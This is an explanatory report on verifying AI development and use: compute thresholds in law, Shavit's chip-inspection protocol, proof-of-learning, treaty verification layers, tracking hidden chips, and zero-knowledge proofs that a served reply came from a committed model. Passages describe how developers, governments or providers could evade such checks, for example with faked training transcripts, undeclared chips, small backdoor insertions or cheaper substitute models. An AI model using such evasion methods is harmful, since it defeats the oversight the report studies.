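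More people were moving between cryptography and AI by 2022, when the Foresight Institute (2022) listed staff from blockchain companies and Anthropic among the participants in the same workshop. Three years later, South (2025) wrote a doctoral thesis at MIT on combining the two fields, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*.

There is less evidence about funding. *Accountable Algorithms* acknowledges an award from the US National Science Foundation and a fellowship from Fordham University, both normal sources for academic work. Two of the 2020 report's five lead authors worked at OpenAI, so an AI company probably paid for part of the research into how outsiders could check AI companies.

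Bluemke and colleagues describe the closest thing to a customer, a project in which Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand planned to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommendation systems. The researchers would use OpenMined's software to run their analyses while the companies kept the systems private. Outsiders now had permission to examine the systems, but only because the two companies had agreed.

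## Checking a training run against a rule

Twitter and Microsoft planned to admit auditors voluntarily. But developers of the largest AI models now have some legal duties, and lawmakers have mostly identified those models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Many proposals for AI treaties use the same measure because an inspector might be able to check it.

### Thresholds and duties

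The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's serious risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A regulator can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁵. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁵ operations at full speed, or about 290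 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. If the two estimates don't match, the regulator knows that something in the records is wrong.

Two inspectors with the same records should arrive at similar counts of the computation used in training. They can't calculate a model's safety this way, and could disagree about it because they have different users or harms in mind. The count is only a proxy for what lawmakers care about, and a threshold based on it goes out of date. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation behind the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months while the legal threshold stays the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also warns that proving a model stayed under a limit doesn't settle whether the limit addresses the danger.

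Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the EU's rules. A California law in force since January 2026 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. A federal order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if the developer agrees, and there is no legal penalty for breaking the safety promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024.

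Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own figures, and none has set up an independent technical check. A numerical rule has existed since 2023, so this is evidence against the first explanation of the delay, that there was no rule to check.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development. A company that slows down on its own can't tell whether its rivals have done the same. The best-known proposal for giving companies and governments that information predates all of these laws.

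### Shavit's protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) proposes a way for a government to check large training runs without reading the developer's secrets. Chinchilla was a language model made by the AI company DeepMind. The paper compares this to monitoring uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and inspectors have to tell which. AI chips can likewise train a harmless model or a forbidden one, and the two training runs look the same from outside the building.

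The scheme would work like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly freezes it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The firmware keeps a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training. It contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, which engineers call checkpoints. The developer gives the inspector hashes of all this.
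3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of every AI chip and its owner. She checks each chip's serial number, looks for physical tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. On a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, the inspector reruns short segments of the training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.
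5. If the transcript is genuine, programs on the same computers check it against the rule.

The snapshots have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one. One chip holds only a fragment of a large model, but that fragment can contain billions of numbers, and a different training run would almost certainly produce different ones.

A model with a single weight shows what rerunning a segment can detect. Suppose the model multiplies its input by the weight, and each training step changes the weight by 0.1 × error × input. The developer declares a checkpoint of 1.2 and says the next example had an input of 2 and a correct answer of 5. The model's answer is 2.4, so the error is 2.6 and the weight should rise by 0.52 to 1.72. If the developer used an example with a correct answer of 9 instead, the next checkpoint will be 2.52. The inspector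 reruns the step from 1.2 with the declared example, gets 1.72 rather than 2.52, and sees that the transcript is false.

Such a transcript could also be used to check rules other than a limit on operations. Shavit's examples include a ban on training data that contain code for computer attacks, and an agreed maximum test score for models trained in a certain way.

He acknowledges gaps in his scheme. Firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. The scheme also relies on chips that can show they are running the approved firmware. A government's engineers could probably defeat a chip's protections if they had unlimited time with it, so he wants inspectors to examine chips in person.

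### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 1% of a developer's chips hold evidence of a violation. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips all hold none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding evidence. If 5% of the chips hold evidence, 59 checks are enough for the same confidence. If only 0.1% do, the inspector needs about 3,000.

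Shavit's formula for the share of chips that hold evidence is, in slightly simplified form:

share = (chips the run needs ÷ chips the developer owns) × (1 − e^(−f × d))

f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day, and d is the number of days in the inspection period. The second bracket allows for chips that took part in the run but happened not to take a snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, this bracket equals 0.95.

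A run of about 10²⁵ operations spread over a year needs about 314 H100s. If the developer owns 100,000, about 0.3% of them hold evidence of the run, and the inspector needs 771 checks a year for a 90% chance of catching it. Shavit's other results, also for a 90% chance, show that the number of checks needed depends heavily on the size of the run.

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for a year | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the owner has 10 million |
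|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, a model from 2020) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Big runs are easy to catch because they leave evidence on many chips, so a regulator who lowers the threshold has to inspect many more chips for the same confidence. Under Shavit's definition, a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit. His figures therefore apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit entered in his formula, and a regulator who wants to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ should enter half that number.

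Several companies could also share a forbidden run so that each uses only a few of its chips, so an international inspectorate would have to treat all the world's chips as one collection. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated 232,000 checks a year, which 232 inspectors could manage at a thousand each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. There are now around 20 million advanced AI chips, according to figures cited in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). If they were all as fast as Shavit assumed, the inspectorate would need roughly twice as many inspectors, which would still make it a small bureaucracy.

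### Can an inspector repeat the training?

The sampling is easier than step 4, which requires the inspector to tell a true transcript from a false one. Shavit left this as an open problem. He built on proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues had designed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to let the owner of a stolen model show that she had trained it. She would save checkpoints during training, and a judge would rerun some of the steps between them.

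Researchers tested how closely a training run can be repeated, using two networks that sort small pictures into categories, each trained on 50,000 pictures. They measured the difference between the repeated and original models as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. After one step, the difference was about 0.1%. After a whole run with the same data, settings and starting weights, it was over 95% for the smaller network, so the copy was almost as different from the original as an unrelated model. Software settings meant to make training repeatable reduced the difference only to about 57%.

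The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of the additions can vary. Each later step builds on the earlier errors.

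A judge can therefore check only short segments and has to accept small differences, which makes some cheating possible. In 2022 all seven inventors of proof-of-learning and a new colleague concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the method wasn't robust against cheating and that nobody could make it provably robust without a better theory of how deep learning works. Shavit's version of the problem is even harder, because a thief wants to fake a history for less than the cost of training, while a government hiding a forbidden model might be willing to pay double.

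In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that take less computation and that an inspector could apply to every segment. They noticed that a language model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and that the effect fades as training continues. An inspector can measure this effect by subtracting the model's error on a passage from its average error on text held back from training. If those errors are 3.0 and 3.2, the passage scores 0.2. If the transcript is true, the average score of a segment's data should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment.

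Tying a training run's randomness to its data makes it harder to invent a history afterwards. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result, together with a short random number, to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document changes the hash, and therefore both the weights and the order. A developer who later claimed to have used a more acceptable dataset would have to explain why the checkpoints fit a different data order.

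The main experiments used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The tests exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs, transcripts with invented checkpoints in the middle, and segments from which the researchers had left out some of the declared data. By checking only 1% of the data, the inspector could run the new tests with about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training.

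Secret additions were harder to find, because an inspector can't test the model's memory of a passage she doesn't know about. Rerunning the segment that contained them did reveal them, but small additions to a few segments could escape detection. Choi and colleagues also excluded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody can fix the training data in advance. This is a serious limitation now that developers use reinforcement learning heavily. Their inspector also needs access to the data and weights, though the researchers suggest running the tests on a secure, isolated cluster.

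A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would avoid both the rounding problem and the need to reveal secrets. But as of 2024, researchers had built practical proofs only for training very simple statistical models, such as linear regression, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The paper instead addresses the rounding problem by having the trainer give the auditor extra information, so that the auditor can reproduce the training on a different kind of chip.

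By September 2026, the company Gensyn had trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights that other people can check bit for bit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that they made every chip add numbers in the same order, which slows training somewhat. They also made each random number depend only on a seed and its position, and kept the data in the same order however many machines were in use. Anyone can now repeat a step of the training on an Nvidia graphics card, an ordinary processor or a recent Apple computer and get exactly the same result. An inspector therefore no longer has to allow for small differences that could hide cheating.

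Donaghy and colleagues claim that the final hash "definitively proves" that they trained the model exactly as declared. This is true only if volunteers together check every step. If a dishonest trainer alters one step in a run of 100,000, checking 300 steps at random has only a 0.3% chance of finding it. Random checks work well for a limit on operations, because a violation has to be large, but badly for a rule against hidden backdoors, which a trainer can add with a few pieces of data. Gensyn also published its weights and data, which the companies that train the largest models are unlikely to do.

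### What a treaty could use now

Diplomats who needed to verify an AI agreement next year couldn't wait for perfect proofs of training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could check on each other, and found that most technical methods needed years of research. But they argued that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

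They also suggest accounting for chip time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If it can account for 250,000 of them, the other 50,000 are too few for a run of 10²⁵ operations, which needs about 116,000 even at full speed. The inspector has to carry the unexplained chip-days forward, because after three such months they total 150,000, which is enough for the run.

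Another suggestion is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out only text. Inspectors could require chips to be kept in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and the inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

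Baker and colleagues combine people and machines in six layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance by itself once fully developed.

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they ran | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Taps on the network | Devices approved by both sides compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
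| Sensors such as power meters | The declared work has to add up to the total activity | Needs trusted computers to rerun some of the work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report what they know | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence in secret | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

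If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it one time in 64. Real failures probably wouldn't be so independent. A government that ran its secret project with a few loyal staff in a closed compound would weaken the last three layers at once. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the closest to ready, and expect that a determined country could get around the first three layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

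Harack describes a design closer to Shavit's. The developer trains the model on its own hardware, which produces commitments to the data and computations during training. Later, the developer brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The commitments show whether these are the original data, and agreed programs then check them against the rule and release only the result. The neutral centre runs only these checks, not the training, so it can be much smaller than the developer's own. Both sides still have to trust the hardware that makes the commitments and build a centre that neither can secretly control. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computing infrastructure "a tall order".

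Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative, and found that those most useful for treaties were among the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against people who are trying to. A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip that tracks its operations would suit a treaty better. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If they had started when Ansari's article appeared in April 2026, the counters would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

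Ansari blames part of this on a split between professions. In his view, policy researchers write about cryptographic attestation and kill switches without asking whether anyone can build them, and hardware engineers rarely consider governance. His account supports the explanation that few people know both fields, although Shavit's and Baker's papers contain a lot of engineering detail.

### Undeclared chips

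All these checks start from a list of declared chips. A government that secretly acquires 10,000 more and trains a forbidden model on them can pass every inspection of the chips it has declared. Some technical papers set this problem aside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to record the traffic of known computing clusters but leaves undeclared ones out of scope.

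Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Governments could count the chips as they left the production line, record each sale and hold the last registered owner responsible for any that disappeared. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

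The register would miss chips sold before it began. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands were already in use, that many lacked the security features he needed, and that governments might not be able to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has since traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.1 million that Epoch attributes to China without naming an owner. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers buildings that hold only 15% of the total.

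Inspectors could look for the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on purchase records, inspections and satellite images, and notes that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss anything smaller.

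At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A hidden site with half as many chips would need about two months, so satellites can't enforce a limit that low. They would be much more useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ operations, which 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach. A country could shorten that time by linking several small sites.

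Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the effort had gone into controlling chips that inspectors already know about. They expect the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of an agreement, as researchers learn to train dangerous models with less computation. They leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, so the problem may be larger than they describe.

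Their most hopeful point is that if governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only at the start of an agreement. The hidden stock couldn't grow after that, and the old chips would gradually wear out or become too slow to matter. But better training methods would let a cheat do more with the same chips, and it isn't clear which change would be faster. Cryptography can't do much about hidden chips, because an unregistered chip produces no records for an inspector to check. Finding one would depend on sales records, intelligence agencies and people willing to talk.

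## Proving which model gave an answer

A customer of an AI service wants to know which model wrote one reply, which is a narrower question than a treaty inspector's. A reply also takes far less computation than a training run, but the customer can't rerun the model to check, because the provider keeps the weights secret and the hardware is expensive. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how the provider can instead commit to a model in advance and then prove that each reply came from it.

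Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Proofs about models are feasible because checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian mathematician, published a simple way to do the check in 1977.

### Checking a product without repeating it

Suppose a provider multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], where each inner bracket is a row. The right answer is [[4, 4], [10, 8]], but the provider claims C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]]. The verifier checks the claim as follows.

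1. She picks a vector, which is a list of numbers, say (1, 1).
2. She multiplies B by the vector. The first row gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the result is (2, 3).
3. She multiplies A by (2, 3) and gets (8, 18).
4. She multiplies C by the original vector and gets (8, 19).

If C were the product of A and B, steps 3 and 4 would give the same result. They don't, so the claim is false.

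The vector (1, 0) would have missed the error, because the error is in the second column of C and the vector's zero cancels that column. B times (1, 0) is (2, 1), A times (2, 1) is (4, 10), and C times (1, 0) is also (4, 10).

If the verifier picks each number in the vector at random from 0 and 1, she misses this error half the time. If she picks from 97 values, she misses it only when the second number is 0, which has a probability of 1/97. A similar limit holds for any false product. In a row that contains an error, if every number in the vector is fixed except one that multiplies a wrong entry, only one value of that last number can make the row's errors cancel out. With p values to choose from, the chance of a miss is therefore at most 1/p. This argument needs a number system in which division always works, called a finite field, so proof systems calculate modulo a large prime, as in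 a Diffie–Hellman exchange. With a prime near 2⁶⁴, the chance of a miss is about one in 18 billion billion.

Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns takes 125 billion multiplications by the usual method. Freivalds' check takes 75 million, about 1,700 times fewer.

The provider must fix its answer before it learns the vector. If it knew that the verifier would use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. In practice, the provider commits to its answer and uses the hash of the commitment to generate the vector, so changing the answer changes the vector. A cheating provider can still try false answers until it gets a vector that fails to expose the error, so the chance of this happening on any one attempt must be tiny. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for language models that does its ordinary arithmetic modulo a prime near 2³¹. A cheating provider could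 easily make two billion attempts, so Sable draws the random numbers for its checks from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ values.

### From one product to a whole network

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have both matrices, but here one of them contains the provider's secret weights. Many proof systems therefore use a related method from around 1990, the sumcheck protocol. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a long list of committed numbers adds up to a claimed total, while the verifier learns only one value at the end. It works for matrix products because each entry in the product is a sum.

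Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the prover claims it adds up to 17. The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover has committed to the list, and therefore to the formula.

1. The prover adds the formula for y = 0 to the formula for y = 1 and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
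2. She picks a random x, say 10. Since 8 + 10 = 18, f(10, 0) and f(10, 1) should add up to 18.
3. The prover sends f(10, y), which is 32y − 7. She tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets −7 and 25, and confirms that they add up to 18.
4. She picks a random y, say 4, and gets 32 × 4 − 7 = 121. The prover must now show that the committed formula gives 121 at (10, 4), which it does.

A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 8 + 2x, which matches the true formula only at x = 0. For any other x, the prover must defend another false claim in the next round, and unless it gets lucky there, the check against the commitment fails at the end. Each round halves the list, so a list of a trillion numbers needs only 40 rounds.

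Sable uses a Reed–Solomon code, the kind that lets a scratched CD play, so that the verifier can carry out the last step without reading the whole list. The prover expands the numbers into a list twice as long before committing to it. Any two different originals produce lists that differ in about half their places, so the verifier can detect a false one by querying a small random selection of places. Sable's verifier makes 153 queries.

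A proof for a whole model links many checks of this kind.

1. The provider commits to the weights once and publishes the commitment.
2. For each reply, it runs the model and commits to the numbers that each layer produces.
3. The hashes of these commitments supply the random numbers.
4. The prover starts with the reply and turns the claim about the last layer's output into a claim about its input, which is the output of the layer before. It repeats this until it reaches the customer's question.
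5. It opens the commitments at the few random points where the checks ended.

A zkSNARK adds random masks so that the opened values reveal nothing about the weights. The verifier needs only the question, the answer, the proof and the published commitment. If the provider used a different model, the opened values won't match the commitment.

### Why neural networks are hard to prove

A network also needs non-linear functions between its matrix products, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Random combinations can't be used to check these functions, because adding before applying the function can give a different result from adding afterward. For −3 and 5, the first order gives 2 and the second gives 5. The usual solution is a table that lists every possible input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. Sable's table has 67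 million rows. A proof for a 4,096-token exchange with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, requires 108 billion lookups, or about 26 million per token.

Rounding makes a model's replies hard to repeat exactly, as it does training runs. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues note that rerunning the same inference often gives different results, and one changed token can change everything after it. A proof needs a single right answer, so most systems prove answers from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that his whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. But the difference in quality can be small. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

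Arithmetic modulo a prime also gives a dishonest prover a new way to cheat. The numbers 7 and 30 are the same modulo 23, so a prover that should use 7 could use 30 and still pass. With a prime near 2³¹, a layer that adds up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, which leaves little margin. Sable therefore has to prove both that the equations hold and that every quantity stays within limits.

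The remaining difficulty is size. For an exchange of 16,384 tokens, Sable's prover has to commit to about 600 billion numbers. They don't fit in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) or its host computer, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates the values it can't store.

### Blockchains paid for faster proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs date from 1985, but for about thirty years few people had a commercial reason to make them fast, until blockchains provided one. A blockchain is a shared record of payments on many computers, each of which normally checks every transaction itself. Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016, used zkSNARKs to hide who paid whom and how much. Other projects then used proofs to save work, because one computer can prove that thousands of transactions are valid and the others only have to check the proof.

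Some of this work carried over to AI directly. ZKML and ezkl, two early tools for proving what a neural network computed, translate the network into the format used by the proof system Halo2. *NanoZK* (2026), a paper on proving language models layer by layer, cites Halo2's manual and credits it to the Zcash Foundation. In 2024 the blockchain company Polyhedra announced that it had made parts of the sumcheck protocol 900 to 2,800 times faster by running them on GPUs, according to The Block's *Polyhedra Sets Sights on Ethereum Roadmap & ZKML*. The comparison was with a single thread of an ordinary processor, so most users would see a smaller gain. Polyhedra presented the result as useful for both machine learning and the Ethereum blockchain.

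AI itself brought in little money at that stage. In 2024, *nChain boosts trust in AI with on-chain ZK Proofs*, an article on the blockchain trade site CoinGeek, described provable AI as mostly academic work with little commercial activity. This supports two of the five explanations. Proofs required too much computation for large models, and this remained true for so long partly because nobody in AI was paying to improve them.

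Early systems handled only small networks. In 2021, zkCNN proved the results of image-recognition networks, and in 2024, zkLLM did the same for language models with 13 billion weights. Solberg compares zkLLM with the two systems from November 2026 by dividing each system's proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of weights each token uses.

| System | Model | Tokens proved together | Seconds | Trillionths of a second per weight and token |
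|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 803 | 30.2 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 | 92.5 | 0.69 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, about 16 billion weights used per token | 24 × 1,024 | 223 | 0.56 |

This measure fell by a factor of about 54 from zkLLM to FlashProve. Newer chips account for part of the drop, and the three systems don't prove exactly the same thing. Sable, for instance, doesn't hide the weights.

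*AViD Workshop 2026* reports on a May talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois. Chen's group is among those that have narrowed the gap between proving and running a model over the past two years. The workshop report describes real-time proofs for the most capable models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Other claims are harder to compare. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, with proofs whose size doesn't grow with the model, though a short proof can still take a very long time to make. The company Attestable reports proving 53 to 77 tokens a second on a model it chose, but it hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't confirm the speed. According to Anthropic's technical report, as relayed by Infobae, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours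 to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, or about 51 seconds per token.

### What Anthropic built

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Two of its eight authors also work for blockchain proof companies, StarkWare and Succinct. One of them, Alessandro Chiesa, helped design the protocol behind Zcash. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) places FlashProve in the same family of hash-based proofs as those used by Starknet, StarkWare's blockchain network. Anthropic says that such proofs should withstand quantum computers.

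The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means it divides many of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. It uses about 17 billion weights per token, and FlashProve's proving time depends mostly on that smaller number. The researchers started from a compressed version with 4-bit weights, published by a third party, and converted its calculations to whole numbers.

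The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and each customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once. The provider has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests, because every batch of proofs reveals a few masked values from the committed weights, and the masks can safely cover only a limited number.

The provider proves replies after the model has written them. A model writes one token at a time, but once the text exists, a computer can check all the positions at once to confirm that each token is the one the model would have chosen. FlashProve handles 24 requests together so it loads each layer's weights only once per batch. One H100 with 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of RAM proves a batch in under four minutes, or about 110 tokens a second. With one request at a time, it proves about 17 tokens a second.

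At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve takes about 2.5 hours to prove a million tokens on one H100, which costs less than $8 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. VerInf would need about 14,300 hours at its reported rate. Part of this difference may come from hardware and batching, but even FlashProve's speed for single requests is about 900 times VerInf's.

Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, several thousand times the size of the text. Checking it without a GPU takes 17 seconds on a processor with 24 threads, or 21 seconds on a single thread. An auditor checking a million tokens would therefore download about 18 GB and run one thread for nearly six hours. These times are reasonable for an audit but too slow for someone waiting for a chatbot to answer.

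The researchers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is secure. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference for the fast one. The fast verifier agreed with the slow one on every test, but it has no formal guarantee. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic warned that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run might not match. Anthropic's model Claude helped optimise the system, which gave the team another reason to write the security claims so that people could audit them.

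### How much proving adds to the bill

Anthropic's researchers found that FlashProve used 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, depending on the load. Song points out that the vLLM figure is the time it takes to read a prompt, and Ticong explains the same in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Customers mostly pay for writing, which is slower per token because the model has to generate tokens one at a time.

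In Solberg's measurements, a standard serving program took 0.46 seconds to read a prompt of 4,096 tokens and then about 0.6 seconds to write 15 more. Services handle many customers at once and write more efficiently than that, but a provider whose models write long replies would probably still see an increase of less than 70 times.

A proof's measured overhead also depends on the speed of the serving program it is compared with. Solberg's proof takes up to 50 times as long as his own whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B takes to do the same work, and about 90 times as long as a faster program that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. For one of the newer Qwen models, the proof takes only 17 times as long, mainly because his program for running that model is slow.

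FlashProve's ratio also doesn't account for how efficiently a provider could serve the whole-number version of the model. The vLLM program ran the model in floating point, but the proof covers the whole-number version. A provider that wanted every reply to pass would have to serve that version to its customers.

The figure of 2.5 GPU-hours per million tokens is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a baseline. For comparison, according to insideHPC's *AI Inference* (2025), NVIDIA reported a top speed of 72,000 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick on a server with eight newer chips, which is less than two minutes of GPU time per million tokens.

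A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would need about 105,000 H100s to prove all of them with FlashProve, or about 105 to prove one reply in a thousand. An auditor could choose the replies at random after the service had sent them, so the service wouldn't know in advance which ones would be checked. As with random inspections of chips, a few hundred checks would probably catch a service that substituted a cheaper model in 1% of cases. This works only if replies from the model the service claims to use reliably pass the check, which they don't at present.

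### The served model and the proved model

FlashProve's strict check accepts a reply only if every checked token is the one the whole-number model ranks highest. AI services usually run in floating point and often choose at random among several likely tokens to vary their replies. The researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference against the whole-number model, without making full proofs. Ticong reports that none matched the model's top choice at every position.

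This result isn't surprising given FlashProve's own measurements, which Solberg cites. The whole-number model and the 16-bit original preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences occurred independently at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. The mismatches therefore don't suggest that anyone switched the model, but a customer who received such a reply couldn't use the strict check to tell an honest provider from a dishonest one.

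FlashProve has a looser policy that allows some departures from the highest-ranked token. The assurance then depends on how much departure the policy allows, and a passing reply no longer shows how the provider produced the text. A cheaper model that often chooses the same words might also pass.

A customer also has to check which tokens a proof covers. The main speed test covered only one token per request, although checking every token of the reply caused no measurable slowdown. The proof doesn't cover the rule for when to stop, so a reply that the provider cuts short still passes. Sable does check the stopping rule and random choices, and it can handle 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are 106 to 477 MiB, and secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for auditors and open models.

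FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, including the prompt, while Llama 4 Maverick accepts up to a million, according to NVIDIA. FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides a model's weights but not its architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers), which some companies also keep secret. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights, and it did not address that problem in this version.

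Song thinks proving a whole-number stand-in is the wrong approach. He would leave the provider's normal floating-point system running, have it commit to its intermediate numbers, and prove only a random sample of the calculations, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, the guarantee of catching a cheating provider applies only if at least half of the computation is wrong. Each sampled calculation then has at least an even chance of exposing the cheating, so the probability that all 105 samples in a group miss it is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song uses that many samples because he assumes a cheating provider might make 2⁶⁴ attempts.

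Song admits that a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass, because his method checks only a sample. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much computation to produce the proof. He argues that real cheating usually affects more of the computation, since a provider that sends a request to a smaller model gets nearly every calculation wrong. His main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time, so his method is much further from working on large models than FlashProve is. Pal and colleagues offer another compromise, which gives weaker guarantees but runs about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method they tested on a model with 7 billion weights.

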